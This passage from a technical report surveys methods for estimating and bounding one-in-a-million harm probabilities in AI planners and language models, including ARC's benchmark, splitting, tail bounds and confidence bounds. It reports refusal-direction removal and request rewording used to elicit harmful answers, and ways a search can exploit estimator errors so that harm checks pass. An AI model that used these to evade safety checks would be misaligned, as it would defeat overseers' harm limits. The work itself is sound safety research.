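ARC also wants to use the estimates in training. One process would look for a distribution of inputs on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, while another adjusted the model to bring the estimate down. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an early version of the method, which approximates the activity in each layer by a normal distribution. Training a model to lower this estimate could reduce catastrophic behaviour, or just reduce the ordinary variation in each layer, as with the plan that had 10% less variation.

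The appeal of this approach, according to Wu, is that an estimator that needs no harmful inputs could reduce even failures that nobody can find. With importance sampling, by contrast, lowering the estimate means finding harmful inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. *Low Probability Estimation* describes simpler versions of the idea as promising but warns that training against an unreliable estimate could lead to "dangerous Goodharting", where the estimated probability falls but the true probability does not.

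Wu saw both outcomes in a small experiment. He trained 16 networks, each with fewer than 100 parameters, to find the second-largest number in a list. He then trained them further to raise an estimate of their accuracy. The estimator divides the possible inputs into regions, approximates each by a normal distribution, and keeps only the 10,000 most probable regions. Wu measured the true accuracy separately, by sampling.

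True accuracy rose in 11 networks and fell in five. On average it rose by 0.5 percentage points, and the largest fall was from 54.2% to 51.1%. Training on a smoothed measure of accuracy, computed from random samples, raised true accuracy by 1.6 points on average and lowered it in only two networks.

When the estimator kept fewer regions, it became a worse guide. Wu's explanation is that training improved the large regions at the expense of the small ones the estimator had dropped. Choosing plans with a harm estimator that drops small regions could likewise shift harm into those regions. The networks in this experiment were right 29% to 86% of the time before the extra training, so the results do not show how large the effect would be for a one-in-a-million event.

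For one network, the estimate was many percentage points too low throughout training, but using it as the training objective still worked best of the three objectives tested. An inaccurate estimate can therefore be useful for improving a model. A harm limit requires a more accurate estimate because the planner compares the estimate with a fixed number.

### Worst-case tail bounds

A planner can avoid choosing a tail shape by using the highest harm probability that any distribution in a broad family allows. The simplest bound of this kind is Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, the probability of a score at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most

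1/(1 + k²).

If the distribution has a single peak, the bound falls to 4/9 of this value for the values of k that matter here. The much stronger assumption that the scores are sub-Gaussian limits how heavy the tail can be and gives a bound of exp(−k²/2).

| Assumption about the scores | Largest harm probability at 4.75 standard deviations | Distance needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.02 in a million | 4.75 |
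| Sub-Gaussian | 13 in a million | 5.3 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 171 in a million | 8.7 |
| Any single-peaked distribution | 1.9% | 667 |
| Any distribution | 4.2% | 1,000 |

The last row uses Cantelli's bound, which holds for every tail shape, so a search cannot exploit the shape. Reducing a plan's variation by 10% lowers this bound by only 18%, but lowers the normal fit's estimate by a factor of 16. However, the bound is far too loose for a one-in-a-million limit, because a plan would meet the limit only if harm began 1,000 standard deviations from the mean.

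Narrower families of distributions give useful numbers, but the planner then has to justify assuming that family for every plan the search might return. For example, the Student t plan's true harm probability is 13 times higher than the sub-Gaussian bound. All these figures are also calculated from the exact mean and standard deviation. In practice, the planner estimates both from runs, and a search favours plans whose estimates are too low.

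### Rival curves and higher thresholds

Fitting several curves to the same runs and checking whether they agree takes less work. A threshold-stability plot applies this idea to one type of curve. The planner refits the tail using only the worst 1% of runs, then the worst 0.1%, and so on, and plots the estimate each time. If the curve suits the tail, the estimate should level off.

The next table applies both checks to the opening example, with a standard deviation of 1. All figures are per million. They assume enough runs to remove chance error, except that the fits in the last row come from runs in which the fault did not occur.

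| True distribution | True harm | Normal fit | Exponential fit, worst 1% | Exponential fit, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Student t | 171 | 1.0 | 143 | 175 |
| Normal with rare fault | 11 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

The checks work well for the Student t plan. The exponential fits give estimates more than 100 times higher than the normal fit, and these change little as the threshold rises. For the normal plan, the exponential estimate keeps falling towards the true value as the threshold rises, a correct sign that the worst 1% starts too close to the centre for an accurate exponential fit. The plan with the rare fault gives the same results as the normal plan, so comparing fitted curves cannot distinguish the two.

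Higher thresholds also leave fewer runs to fit. With 10,000 runs, the worst 0.1% is ten runs, and chance alone then typically throws off the exponential estimate for the normal plan by a factor of about seven. Among many plans, some will by luck have estimates that are low and appear stable.

A planner can make the comparison harder to exploit by always using the highest of the rival estimates. In the main test by Jones and colleagues, the higher of the two forecasts would have been too low at most 34% of the time, because it is too low only when both are. This rule also rejects more plans that are safe. It would reject the normal plan in the table even if that plan's true harm probability were well below the limit.

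### Buffered failure probability

Some engineers replace the harm probability with a more cautious measure called the buffered failure probability. It is the share of worst outcomes whose average score equals the score at which harm begins. Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, describe how to estimate it from simulations:

1. Sort the runs from the highest score to the lowest.
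2. Average the top two scores, then the top three, and so on until the average falls below the harm threshold.
3. Count the runs included just before that happened and divide by the total number of runs.

Suppose harm begins at a score of 100, and the five highest scores in a million runs are 130, 105, 90, 80 and 70. Two runs are harmful, so the ordinary estimate is two in a million. The top four scores average 101 and the top five average 95, so the buffered estimate is four in a million.

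The buffered failure probability is never below the ordinary one, and it is about 2.7 times as high when the scores have an exponential distribution. It also accounts for severity. In the rare-fault example, if the fault pushes the score to ten standard deviations, the buffered failure probability is about 83 in a million, while the ordinary probability is 11 in a million. A planner cannot hide a severe failure by turning near misses into slightly safer runs, because those runs still count towards the average.

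The buffered measure is also easier to optimise because it responds to small changes in the scores, whereas an ordinary harm count changes only when a run crosses the threshold. Byun, de Oliveira and Royset (2022) used the buffered measure in *S-BORM* to design systems with up to 108 combinations of component failures, and their algorithm took less than a minute.

Buffering protects against selection mainly by acting as a safety factor. In the thousand-plan example with σ = 1, multiplying every estimate by 2.7 would reduce the expected number of unsafe plans that pass from 36 to about 2.5, but there would still be a 92% chance that at least one passes. These figures assume that the buffered estimates have the same relative error as the ordinary ones. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that averages over the worst outcomes are less stable when the tail is heavy, because a few extreme runs have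 a large effect.

The buffer does not correct for fitting the wrong curve. With the threshold at 4.75 standard deviations, a normal fit gives a buffered failure probability of 2.7 in a million, far below the true 171 in a million if the scores follow a Student t distribution. The buffer also doesn't help when no run reaches the threshold, because the buffered estimate is then zero and the plan still passes.

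## Choosing an estimator: tests against known probabilities

A planner choosing an estimator would like to see how each one performs on events with known probabilities. Few such tests exist for one-in-a-million events, because finding the true probability usually takes about a hundred million simulations. Small language models need so little compute that they can be run billions of times, which makes them good test cases even though the rare events in question are often harmless.

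### A benchmark with counted answers

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) defines the task as estimating the probability, over random inputs, that a model's output has some property, such as setting off a catastrophe detector. In the paper's benchmark, the property is whether the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular target token, which is easier to check.

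The benchmark covers three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. In each of these 24 settings, Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. The test uses 256 target tokens per setting, with counted probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. A one-in-a-million target appears about 4,300 times in the count, so its counted probability has a relative error of 1.5%. A one-in-a-billion target would appear about four times on average, which gives a relative error of 48%.

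Each estimator had a budget of 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536. Direct sampling with that budget has a 6% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event even once. Wu and Hilton's main methods work as follows:

- The *token sampler* (ITGIS) is an importance sampler that draws each input token independently. It uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score at each position, and makes those tokens more common.
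- The *random-walk sampler* (MHIS) is an importance sampler that moves through whole inputs by changing tokens and favours inputs that give the target a high score.
- *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) does not search for unusual inputs. It records the model's final internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each state into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, and pairs every first part with every remainder. From 65,536 states it gets 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share in which the target wins. This is correct only if the two parts are independent.

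Wu and Hilton found that the importance samplers beat QLD, and that all three beat direct sampling. But before scoring the methods, they replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, and chose a, b and c using the counted answers. This calibration can turn an estimate of zero into a small positive number and remove much of a method's usual bias. A planner has no counted answers to calibrate with, so the ranking may not hold for the raw estimates it would use.

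### Scoring a tenfold error

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is zero for a correct estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂. Suppose p is one in a million. An estimate of one in ten million is ten times too low and has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. An estimate of one in 100,000 is ten times too high and has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The underestimate therefore costs nearly five times as much as the overestimate. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which is why the benchmark needed the calibration.

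Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a "shifted-power" loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is:

p^(α−2−γ) × ∫ |t − p| (t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken over all t between p and p̂.

The factor (t + ε)^(−α) is largest near zero, so the loss penalizes underestimates more as α rises. A small ε keeps the loss finite, and a positive γ gives extra weight to the rarest events. When γ = 0 and ε is negligible, α = 1.5 gives equal penalties to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

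| Loss | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | 100 times too low | 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in powers of ten | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 16 | 16 |
| Itakura–Saito (α = 2) | 6.7 | 1.4 | 94 | 3.6 |
| Shifted-power, α = 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 | 4,900 | 0.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of about 2 for ordinary product oversight and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. The loss for a zero estimate depends heavily on ε. With the ε they use at α = 2, estimating zero for a one-in-a-million event gives a loss of about three million, as much as 450,000 tenfold underestimates combined. The average loss can therefore depend more on a few zero estimates than on the typical error.

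Under a harm limit, a planner would also learn less from these losses than from the share of unsafe plans that pass and the share of safe plans that fail. A tenfold underestimate doesn't matter if the plan's true harm probability is one in 100 million, because the plan should pass anyway, but an estimate only 20% too low can let through a plan just above the limit.

### Splitting on a model's internal states

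Parulekar and Liu also added a splitting method to the benchmark. It starts with 2,000 recorded internal states, scores each state by the target token's lead over the best other token, and keeps the top 40% at each level. Reaching a probability of one in a million takes about 15 levels.

The method alters internal states rather than text because text is hard to alter gradually. It fits a heavy-tailed Student t distribution to the recorded states to determine which altered states are plausible. The estimate is therefore a probability under the fitted distribution, which may assign probability to states that no input can produce.

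They scored all the methods without calibration and fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had worsened its results. The table gives the methods' average losses over the eight kinds of input.

| Layers | α | Random-walk sampler | Token sampler | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
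| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

The importance samplers, which had performed best in the original comparison, came last. They often found no input that produced the target, and then returned zero. Splitting is better than QLD or roughly level with it when the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but QLD is clearly better when the loss penalizes underestimates more. QLD usually overestimates the probability, while splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low.

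The symmetric result favours splitting less near a one-in-a-million limit. Parulekar and Liu break down the α = 1.5 losses by how often each target appeared in the count. For targets between about 0.5 and 10 in a million, QLD had the lower loss on the two-layer model (15 against 89) and the four-layer model (10 against 31), and the two methods had almost equal losses on the one-layer model. Splitting's advantage came mostly from rarer targets, where QLD's overestimates are larger. Even a loss of 10 is equivalent to every estimate being off by a factor of nearly 50, although a few extreme errors can produce the same average.

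Splitting's worst underestimates seem to come from the fitted distribution. In a small test on hexadecimal inputs with 12 targets, 92% of estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 8% with the Student t distribution used in the main tests and none with an even heavier-tailed one.

Repeating the method does not reveal these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on each of 264 targets, including some they had picked because the first estimate was far too low. The five estimates for a target usually agreed closely. In every setting, differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance in log-scale error, and the rest came from differences between targets.

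The comparison also gives splitting far more computing time, about seven minutes per target compared with one or two seconds for QLD. For 1,000 plans, splitting would take about five days and QLD less than half an hour.

### Steering a model towards harmful answers

The benchmark varies the input and always takes the model's most likely output. Angell and colleagues instead fix a query and estimate the probability that a randomly sampled answer is harmful. Their importance sampler draws answers from a copy of the model altered to refuse less often.

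The copy is the original model with a "refusal direction" partly removed from its internal activity as it writes. This direction is the difference between the model's average internal activity on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. Two further settings keep the copy close to the original. One mixes the two models' probabilities for each token, and the other switches to the original model after a certain number of tokens.

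Mixing at every token limits the importance weights much less than mixing whole runs does. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, each token can at most double the weight, so over 20 tokens the limit is 2²⁰, or about a million. Switching to the original model early helps because the tokens it generates leave the weight unchanged.

Angell and colleagues chose the settings on 10% of their 313 harmful requests and then used the same proposal for all of them. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with reference values from 10,000 ordinary samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. On requests meant to draw out flattery or invented facts, the advantage over ordinary sampling was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

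The reference values are too coarse to test small probabilities. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in them. The accuracy comparison excludes requests with a reference value of zero, which were 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A planner looking for the lowest harm probability would be choosing mainly among these excluded requests.

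Leaving out requests with a reference value of zero distorts the comparison for the few low-probability requests that remain. A request with a true harm probability of one in 100,000 has a 10% chance of a non-zero reference value. Any non-zero value is at least one in 10,000, which is ten times the true probability, so a correct estimate would look far too low.

Some reported estimates are far too low for the reference samples to confirm. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. If 10,000 ordinary samples contain no harmful answer, the planner can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about three in 10,000, which is 60 million times the Phi-4 estimate. If that estimate is right, direct sampling would produce on average one harmful answer in about 200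 billion. The estimate may be right, but an importance sampler could also return a value this low if it missed the more likely kinds of harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and estimated the harm probability of every version. For the request above, the most harmful rewording had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000 for Phi-4, about 300 million times the original estimate. They then drew new, ordinary samples for the highest-rated rewordings. Within 100 samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests. This is good evidence that the high estimates identify real risks. A planner would need to check the lowest-rated version in the same way, but 100 samples of it would almost always contain no harm, whether the estimate was right or thousands of times too low.

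### Other comparisons with direct sampling

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their sampler repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and favours endings with more extreme readability scores. They combined runs with different strengths of this preference and compared the result with 4.2 million ordinary stories, using about the same total compute for each method.

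The ordinary sample had no stories in the far tail to compare with, so Dorman and colleagues checked how much the estimates changed when they doubled the length of the runs. They found that some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%, and they take this to mean that the order of magnitude is probably right. This check cannot detect a kind of story that both the shorter and the longer runs missed.

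So far, estimators have been tested on larger models only at much higher probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation to find random prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. In all four cases where they compared it with direct sampling, the average probability estimate from five runs fell within the direct sample's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range those cases cover. The smallest probability they report for any model is about two in 10,000, more than 200 times a one-in-a-million limit.

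When direct sampling would take too much computation, a proven lower bound on the harm probability can still show that an estimate is too low. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute such a bound by searching the tree of possible answers to a prompt, starting with the branches most likely to lead to harm. They report useful bounds even when the harm probability is extremely small. If the bound is above the harm limit, the planner can reject the plan whatever the estimate is. A low bound does not show that a plan is safe, because the search may not have reached the harmful answers.

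### When overestimates make a better filter

An estimator that errs high can be the safer choice under a harm limit even if it is much less accurate. Suppose two estimators are applied to the 1,000 plans that are all ten times over the limit, and both have errors that are normally distributed on a log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.7 powers of ten. The first has the correct median. The second is typically 100 times too high, so its average squared error in powers of ten is nine times as large as the first's.

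| | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans that pass, out of 1,000 | 77 | 0.01 |
| Chance that any unsafe plan passes | practically 100% | 0.9% |
| Chance that a plan at a tenth of the limit passes | 92% | 8% |
| Chance that a plan at a hundredth of the limit passes | 99.8% | 50% |

The second estimator is a much safer filter, but it rejects most plans that are only moderately safe. The planner could get exactly the same results by multiplying the first estimator's numbers by 100 as a safety margin.

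Multiplying the estimates cannot remove the scatter (how much the error varies from plan to plan), and the scatter determines how large the margin has to be. The first estimator needs a margin of about 100 to keep the chance of accepting any of the 1,000 unsafe plans below 1%. In Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs, the standard deviation of the error across targets ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 powers of ten for QLD and from 0.7 to 3.1 for splitting, depending on the setting. If the errors were normally distributed, the margin would be about five million at 1.8 and over a trillion at 3.1. QLD's smaller scatter is therefore a better reason to prefer it than its tendency to overestimate, although neither method would be usable in its worst setting.

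QLD does not always overestimate either. On hexadecimal inputs with the two-layer model, its average Itakura–Saito loss was about 14,600. Some of its estimates must have been far too low, because even an estimate a million times too high gives a loss of only about 13. As with any method that assumes independence, a search could favour plans for which that assumption makes harm look too rare.

### Testing the estimate that a planner would choose

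As far as these papers report, none of them picks the case with the lowest estimate and checks whether that estimate is right. Average losses do not answer this question, but Wu and Hilton's benchmark already has what such a test needs:

1. In each setting, take the targets with a counted probability above one in a million. Any estimate below the limit is then a mistake.
2. Record how many of these targets each estimator would let through.
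3. Find the target with the lowest estimate, and divide its counted probability by that estimate.
4. Repeat this with random groups of five, ten and 20 targets to see how the error grows with the number of candidates.
5. Run the same steps on all 256 targets, and record how often the chosen target is really below the limit and how many safe targets the estimator rejects.

The counted probabilities come from separate runs not used in the choice, so selection does not bias them. About a quarter of all targets lie above 0.5 in a million, so Step 1 probably leaves a few dozen targets per setting. If 40 targets had the same true probability, and an estimator had the correct median but a scatter of 0.7 powers of ten, the lowest estimate would typically be about 30 times too low.

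The test would still be easier than a real search, because nobody designed the target tokens to get low estimates. A harder version would let an optimiser change the distribution of inputs to lower a target's estimate, then count that target again on 4.3 billion new inputs. Comparing the fall in the estimate with the fall in the count would show how much of the improvement was real.

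## Screening plans by upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound is a number, computed from samples, that exceeds the true harm probability with a stated confidence, such as 95%. A planner can compare this bound, rather than the estimate, with the harm limit L. A plan then passes only if its samples are strong evidence that its harm probability is below the limit.

### The procedure

1. Choose δ, the acceptable chance of letting through any plan over the limit, for example 5%.
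2. For each of the M plans, compute a bound U that falls below the plan's true harm probability with a chance of at most δ/M.
3. Reject every plan with U ≥ L.
4. Carry out the most rewarding plan that remains. If none remains, do nothing.

A plan over the limit can pass only if its bound is below its true harm probability. Each bound has at most a δ/M chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the M bounds is too low is at most δ, even if the plans share random numbers. The chance of choosing a plan over the limit is therefore also at most δ, however the planner chooses among the plans that pass, and even if unsafe plans have higher rewards.

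Dividing δ by the number of plans is called the Bonferroni correction. Without it, the chance of at least one mistake among N independent tests is 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). At δ = 5%, this chance is 40% for ten plans and 99.4% for a hundred. If 1,000 plans were all just over the limit, uncorrected 95% bounds would let through up to 50 on average.

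### Bounds from counted harm

For crude Monte Carlo, the simplest case is a plan with no harm in n runs. A plan with harm probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np), of producing such a record. Setting this chance equal to δ gives the bound

U = ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so U is 3/n, and a single plan needs 3 million harmless runs to meet a limit of one in a million. With 1,000 plans and an overall δ of 5%, each plan's share is 0.005%, and ln(1/δ) rises to 9.9. Each plan then needs 9.9 million harmless runs, only 3.3 times as many as a plan screened alone. At one second per run, screening the whole list takes about 314 years, compared with more than 3,000 years to estimate every plan's harm probability to within 10%.

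If k runs are harmful, the count is very nearly a Poisson random number, and the bound follows from the largest mean that could plausibly produce k or fewer. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) gives the standard formula in terms of the chi-square distribution. For a one-sided bound, it becomes

U = χ²/(2n),

where χ² is the 1 − δ quantile with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom. The next table shows how many runs bring this bound down to one in a million.

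| Harmful runs seen | Runs needed, one plan | Runs needed for each of 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 9.9 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 12.5 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 14.7 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 20.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 28.8 million |

The planner has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a plan is exactly at the limit, and the planner checks the uncorrected 95% bound after 3.0, 4.7 and 6.3 million runs, stopping as soon as the plan passes. The chance of passing is then 9.4% instead of 5%, and it keeps growing with further checks. Dividing δ among the planned checks keeps the overall chance at or below δ.

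Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, compare several ways to compute a bound from a count. The "exact" interval uses the binomial distribution directly, and the chi-square formula is its rare-event version. It always reaches the stated confidence and usually exceeds it, because the count can only be a whole number. The textbook interval assumes that the estimate is normally distributed:

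U = p̂ + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

with z = 1.64 for one plan and 3.89 for 1,000. Bai and Lam show that its coverage can fall far below the stated level, although its width is of the right order once there are enough harmful runs. The Wilson interval, a refinement of it, usually comes close to the stated level but has no guarantee either. They recommend the exact interval when the stated confidence must hold.

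The normal bound is dangerous for screening because it is zero when the estimate is zero. If the planner runs each plan in the thousand-plan example 100,000 times, about 368 plans will have no harmful run. Those plans all get a normal bound of zero and pass, whatever correction the planner applies. Their exact bound is 99 in a million, so none of them passes under the exact method.

Even with many harmful runs, the correction makes the normal bound less reliable, because the corrected bound depends on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is poor. Suppose a plan's harm probability is exactly at the limit and it gets 20 million runs, of which we expect 20 to be harmful. The uncorrected bound wrongly falls below the limit 6.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The corrected bound does so 0.21% of the time, about 40 times as often as intended. With 1,000 such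 plans, there is an 88% chance that at least one would pass under the corrected bound.

### Bounds for importance sampling

Importance sampling has no exact bound, because the distribution of the weights is usually unknown. The standard bound is again the normal approximation, U = p̂(1 + z r̂), where r̂ is the apparent relative error. In the one-input example with 540 draws, r̂ is about 10%, so the corrected bound is about 1.4 times the estimate.

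Because the weights are skewed, low estimates tend to come with low standard errors, which makes coverage too low. Bai and colleagues found that 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time in one case, even with a sampler that met the usual efficiency criteria. A wider type of interval had coverage of at least 97.5%. *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling* (2010) reports the same weakness in a different task, constructing confidence intervals for a parameter of a statistical model. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, uncorrected intervals could have much lower coverage than stated, while corrected intervals kept their stated coverage without becoming excessively long.

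If the planner can prove that no harmful draw has a weight above some number B, a guaranteed bound is available. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove such a bound for any independent draws with values between 0 and 1. Rescaled to weights between 0 and B, it is

U = p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the contributions, counting harmless draws as zero. For M plans, δ becomes δ/M. The middle term resembles the normal bound. The last term covers large weights that the batch may have missed, and it holds at every sample size.

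In the one-input example, the weight of a harmful draw cannot exceed 13 in a million. With the correction for 1,000 plans, the bound is about twice the estimate at 540 draws and 1.2 times the estimate at 5,000. A guaranteed bound is therefore practical when the harmful set has a single dominating point and the planner knows where that point is.

Without that knowledge, the last term is usually too large. For 1,000 plans, it stays above one in a million until n reaches about 25 million times B. Taking 10% of the sampler's draws from the original distribution ensures that B is at most 10, but the planner still needs 250 million draws per plan, compared with 9.9 million for crude simulation.

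Capping the weights artificially does not help, because the bound then applies to the capped average, which is too low.

### Bounds for splitting

Last-particle splitting has an unusually convenient bound. With N particles and perfect replacements, the number of removals J has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). A lower confidence limit on that mean gives an upper bound on p:

U = exp(−χ²/(2N)),

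where χ² is now the δ quantile with 2J degrees of freedom. Bachoc, Bachouch and Lenôtre (2014), in *Hastings-Metropolis algorithm on Markov chains for small-probability estimation*, give a simpler 95% interval for large N, with the upper end

p̂ × exp(1.96√(ln(1/p̂)/N)).

A one-sided bound for 1,000 plans uses a normal quantile of 3.89 instead of 1.96. For a one-in-a-million harm and 1,390 particles, the Poisson formula and the simpler formula both give a bound about 1.5 times the estimate. With 14 particles, the Poisson formula gives about 57 times the estimate and the simpler one about 51 times. A different normal approximation in *Moving Particles* gives only about 31 times, so the planner should use the Poisson formula when there are few particles.

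The guarantee depends on perfect replacements. Bachoc and colleagues, who used the method to estimate how many neutrons pass through a radiation shield, say their confidence interval assumes infinitely many Markov chain moves per replacement. *Moving Particles* reports that, with 20 moves per replacement, the removal counts in its examples matched a Poisson distribution well even with few particles. With that many moves, a 1,390-particle run needs about 380,000 simulations instead of about 20,000.

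### Safe plans lost

The thousand-plan example has a known lognormal error, so its bound is exact. Since p̂ = p × exp(σZ − σ²/2), the bound is

U = p̂ × exp(zσ + σ²/2).

The next table shows what this means with z = 3.89, the correction for 1,000 plans.

| σ | Bound divided by estimate | Estimate needed to pass | Chance that a plan at a tenth of the limit passes | Chance at a hundredth of the limit |
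|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.67 in a million | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 0.13 in a million | 76% | practically 100% |
| 1 | 81 | 0.012 in a million | 5.6% | 76% |
| 2 | 18,000 | 0.00006 in a million | 0.3% | 5.6% |

With σ = 1, about 36 of the 1,000 plans pass on their raw estimates, although every plan is ten times over the limit. With the corrected bound, the chance that any plan passes is less than one in a million, far below the guaranteed 5%, which applies to plans just over the limit.

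The corrected bound also rejects most safe plans. In the earlier list of 900 plans at one in ten million and 100 plans at one in 100,000, with σ = 1, about 898 safe plans and 3.6 unsafe ones pass on raw estimates. With the corrected bound, about 50 safe plans pass and practically no unsafe ones. If the unsafe plans all have higher rewards, the planner's chance of choosing one falls from 97% to practically zero. Reducing σ to 0.5 raises the number of safe plans that pass the corrected bound to about 690.

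More accurate estimates tighten the bound much more than a shorter list of plans does. Going from 1,000 plans to a million raises z from 3.89 to 5.33. This raises the bound from 1.5 to 1.7 times the estimate at σ = 0.1, and from 81 to about 340 times at σ = 1.

### Testing in a fixed order

The planner can avoid the correction by ordering the plans before looking at any data. In fixed-sequence testing, which *Learn then Test* (2021) describes, the planner tests the plans in that order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first that fails. An unsafe plan can pass only if the first unsafe plan in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

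This suits a list with a natural order of safety, such as 1,000 versions of a delivery route at increasing speeds. The planner starts with the slowest, and each version needs 3 million harmless runs instead of 9.9 million. In the *Learn then Test* experiments, the method found many more acceptable settings than the Bonferroni correction did.

But a single unlucky failure ends the sequence. A plan with a harm probability of one in 100 million still has a 3% chance of at least one harmful run in 3 million. If 100 such plans were tested in sequence, each with its own random numbers, they would all pass only 5% of the time. *Learn then Test* also has a version with several starting points, which divides δ among them. With 20 starting points, each plan needs 6 million harmless runs, and a failure ends only one of the 20 sequences.

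### Adaptive searches and unlimited plans

The correction has to count every plan that could have passed, including those the search discarded. If an optimizer proposes new plans based on earlier results, there is no fixed list of plans to count.

One solution is to draw new random numbers for each proposed plan and give the k-th plan an error allowance of δ/(k(k + 1)). These allowances never add up to more than δ, however long the search continues. Each plan is fixed before its own runs begin, so earlier results can safely influence which plan is proposed. The first plan needs 3.7 million harmless runs and the thousandth needs 16.8 million.

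If the search tests all plans on the same random inputs, it can adapt its plans to those inputs, so the correction must cover every plan the search could have built. For an infinite family, Maurer and Pontil replace the number of plans with a covering number, which counts the plans that behave noticeably differently from one another on a sample of a given size. Their bound has the same form as before but larger constants.

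This takes a lot of computation when the search is flexible. Deo and Murthy's distributor had 30 capacities to adjust. If the covering number for such a family grows like the 30th power of the sample size, a typical rate for 30 adjustable numbers, the bound can fall below one in a million only with about 11 billion shared random inputs. The planner would have to simulate every plan it considered on all of them.

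### Penalizing variance instead of setting a limit

Machine learning researchers have used similar bounds to choose between options, without a fixed limit. Maurer and Pontil propose selecting the option with the lowest value of

estimate + λ√(V/n),

where λ controls how strongly to penalize uncertain estimates. They prove that if some best option has zero variance, the expected shortfall from the best option can shrink in proportion to 1/n. In an example they construct, choosing by the estimate alone cannot do better than 1/√n.

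*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) applies the idea to learning from logged data, where importance weights make some policies' estimates much noisier than others'. The method was tested on four datasets in which a policy assigns labels to items such as documents. A weak model chose labels for the training items, and the learner received only the number of those labels that were wrong. Over ten repetitions, the variance penalty reduced errors significantly on every dataset. With one training method, the average number of wrong labels per item fell from 2.81 to 2.20 on one dataset but only from 0.921 to 0.918 on another.

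These results show that penalizing variance improves choices when errors are common and the noisy options have visibly high variance, but not that the chosen policy meets a limit. Swaminathan and Joachims set λ by testing on held-out data, so the penalized estimate is not a confidence bound. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) restates the full bound with a term C/n, where C measures the complexity of the set of policies and n is the number of logged examples. For a one-in-a-million limit, that term alone requires about C million logged examples.

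Training can still favour policies that avoid the logged actions, a problem called propensity overfitting. The penalty does not prevent this because such policies can have a sample variance of zero. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale losses to lie between −1 and 0, so that missing data makes a policy look worse. For a harm probability, this amounts to estimating the probability of a safe outcome and subtracting it from one. In a related approach, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) clips the weights to leave out poorly explored regions, then combines an inner confidence interval for what those regions could contribute with an outer one for the limited number of samples.

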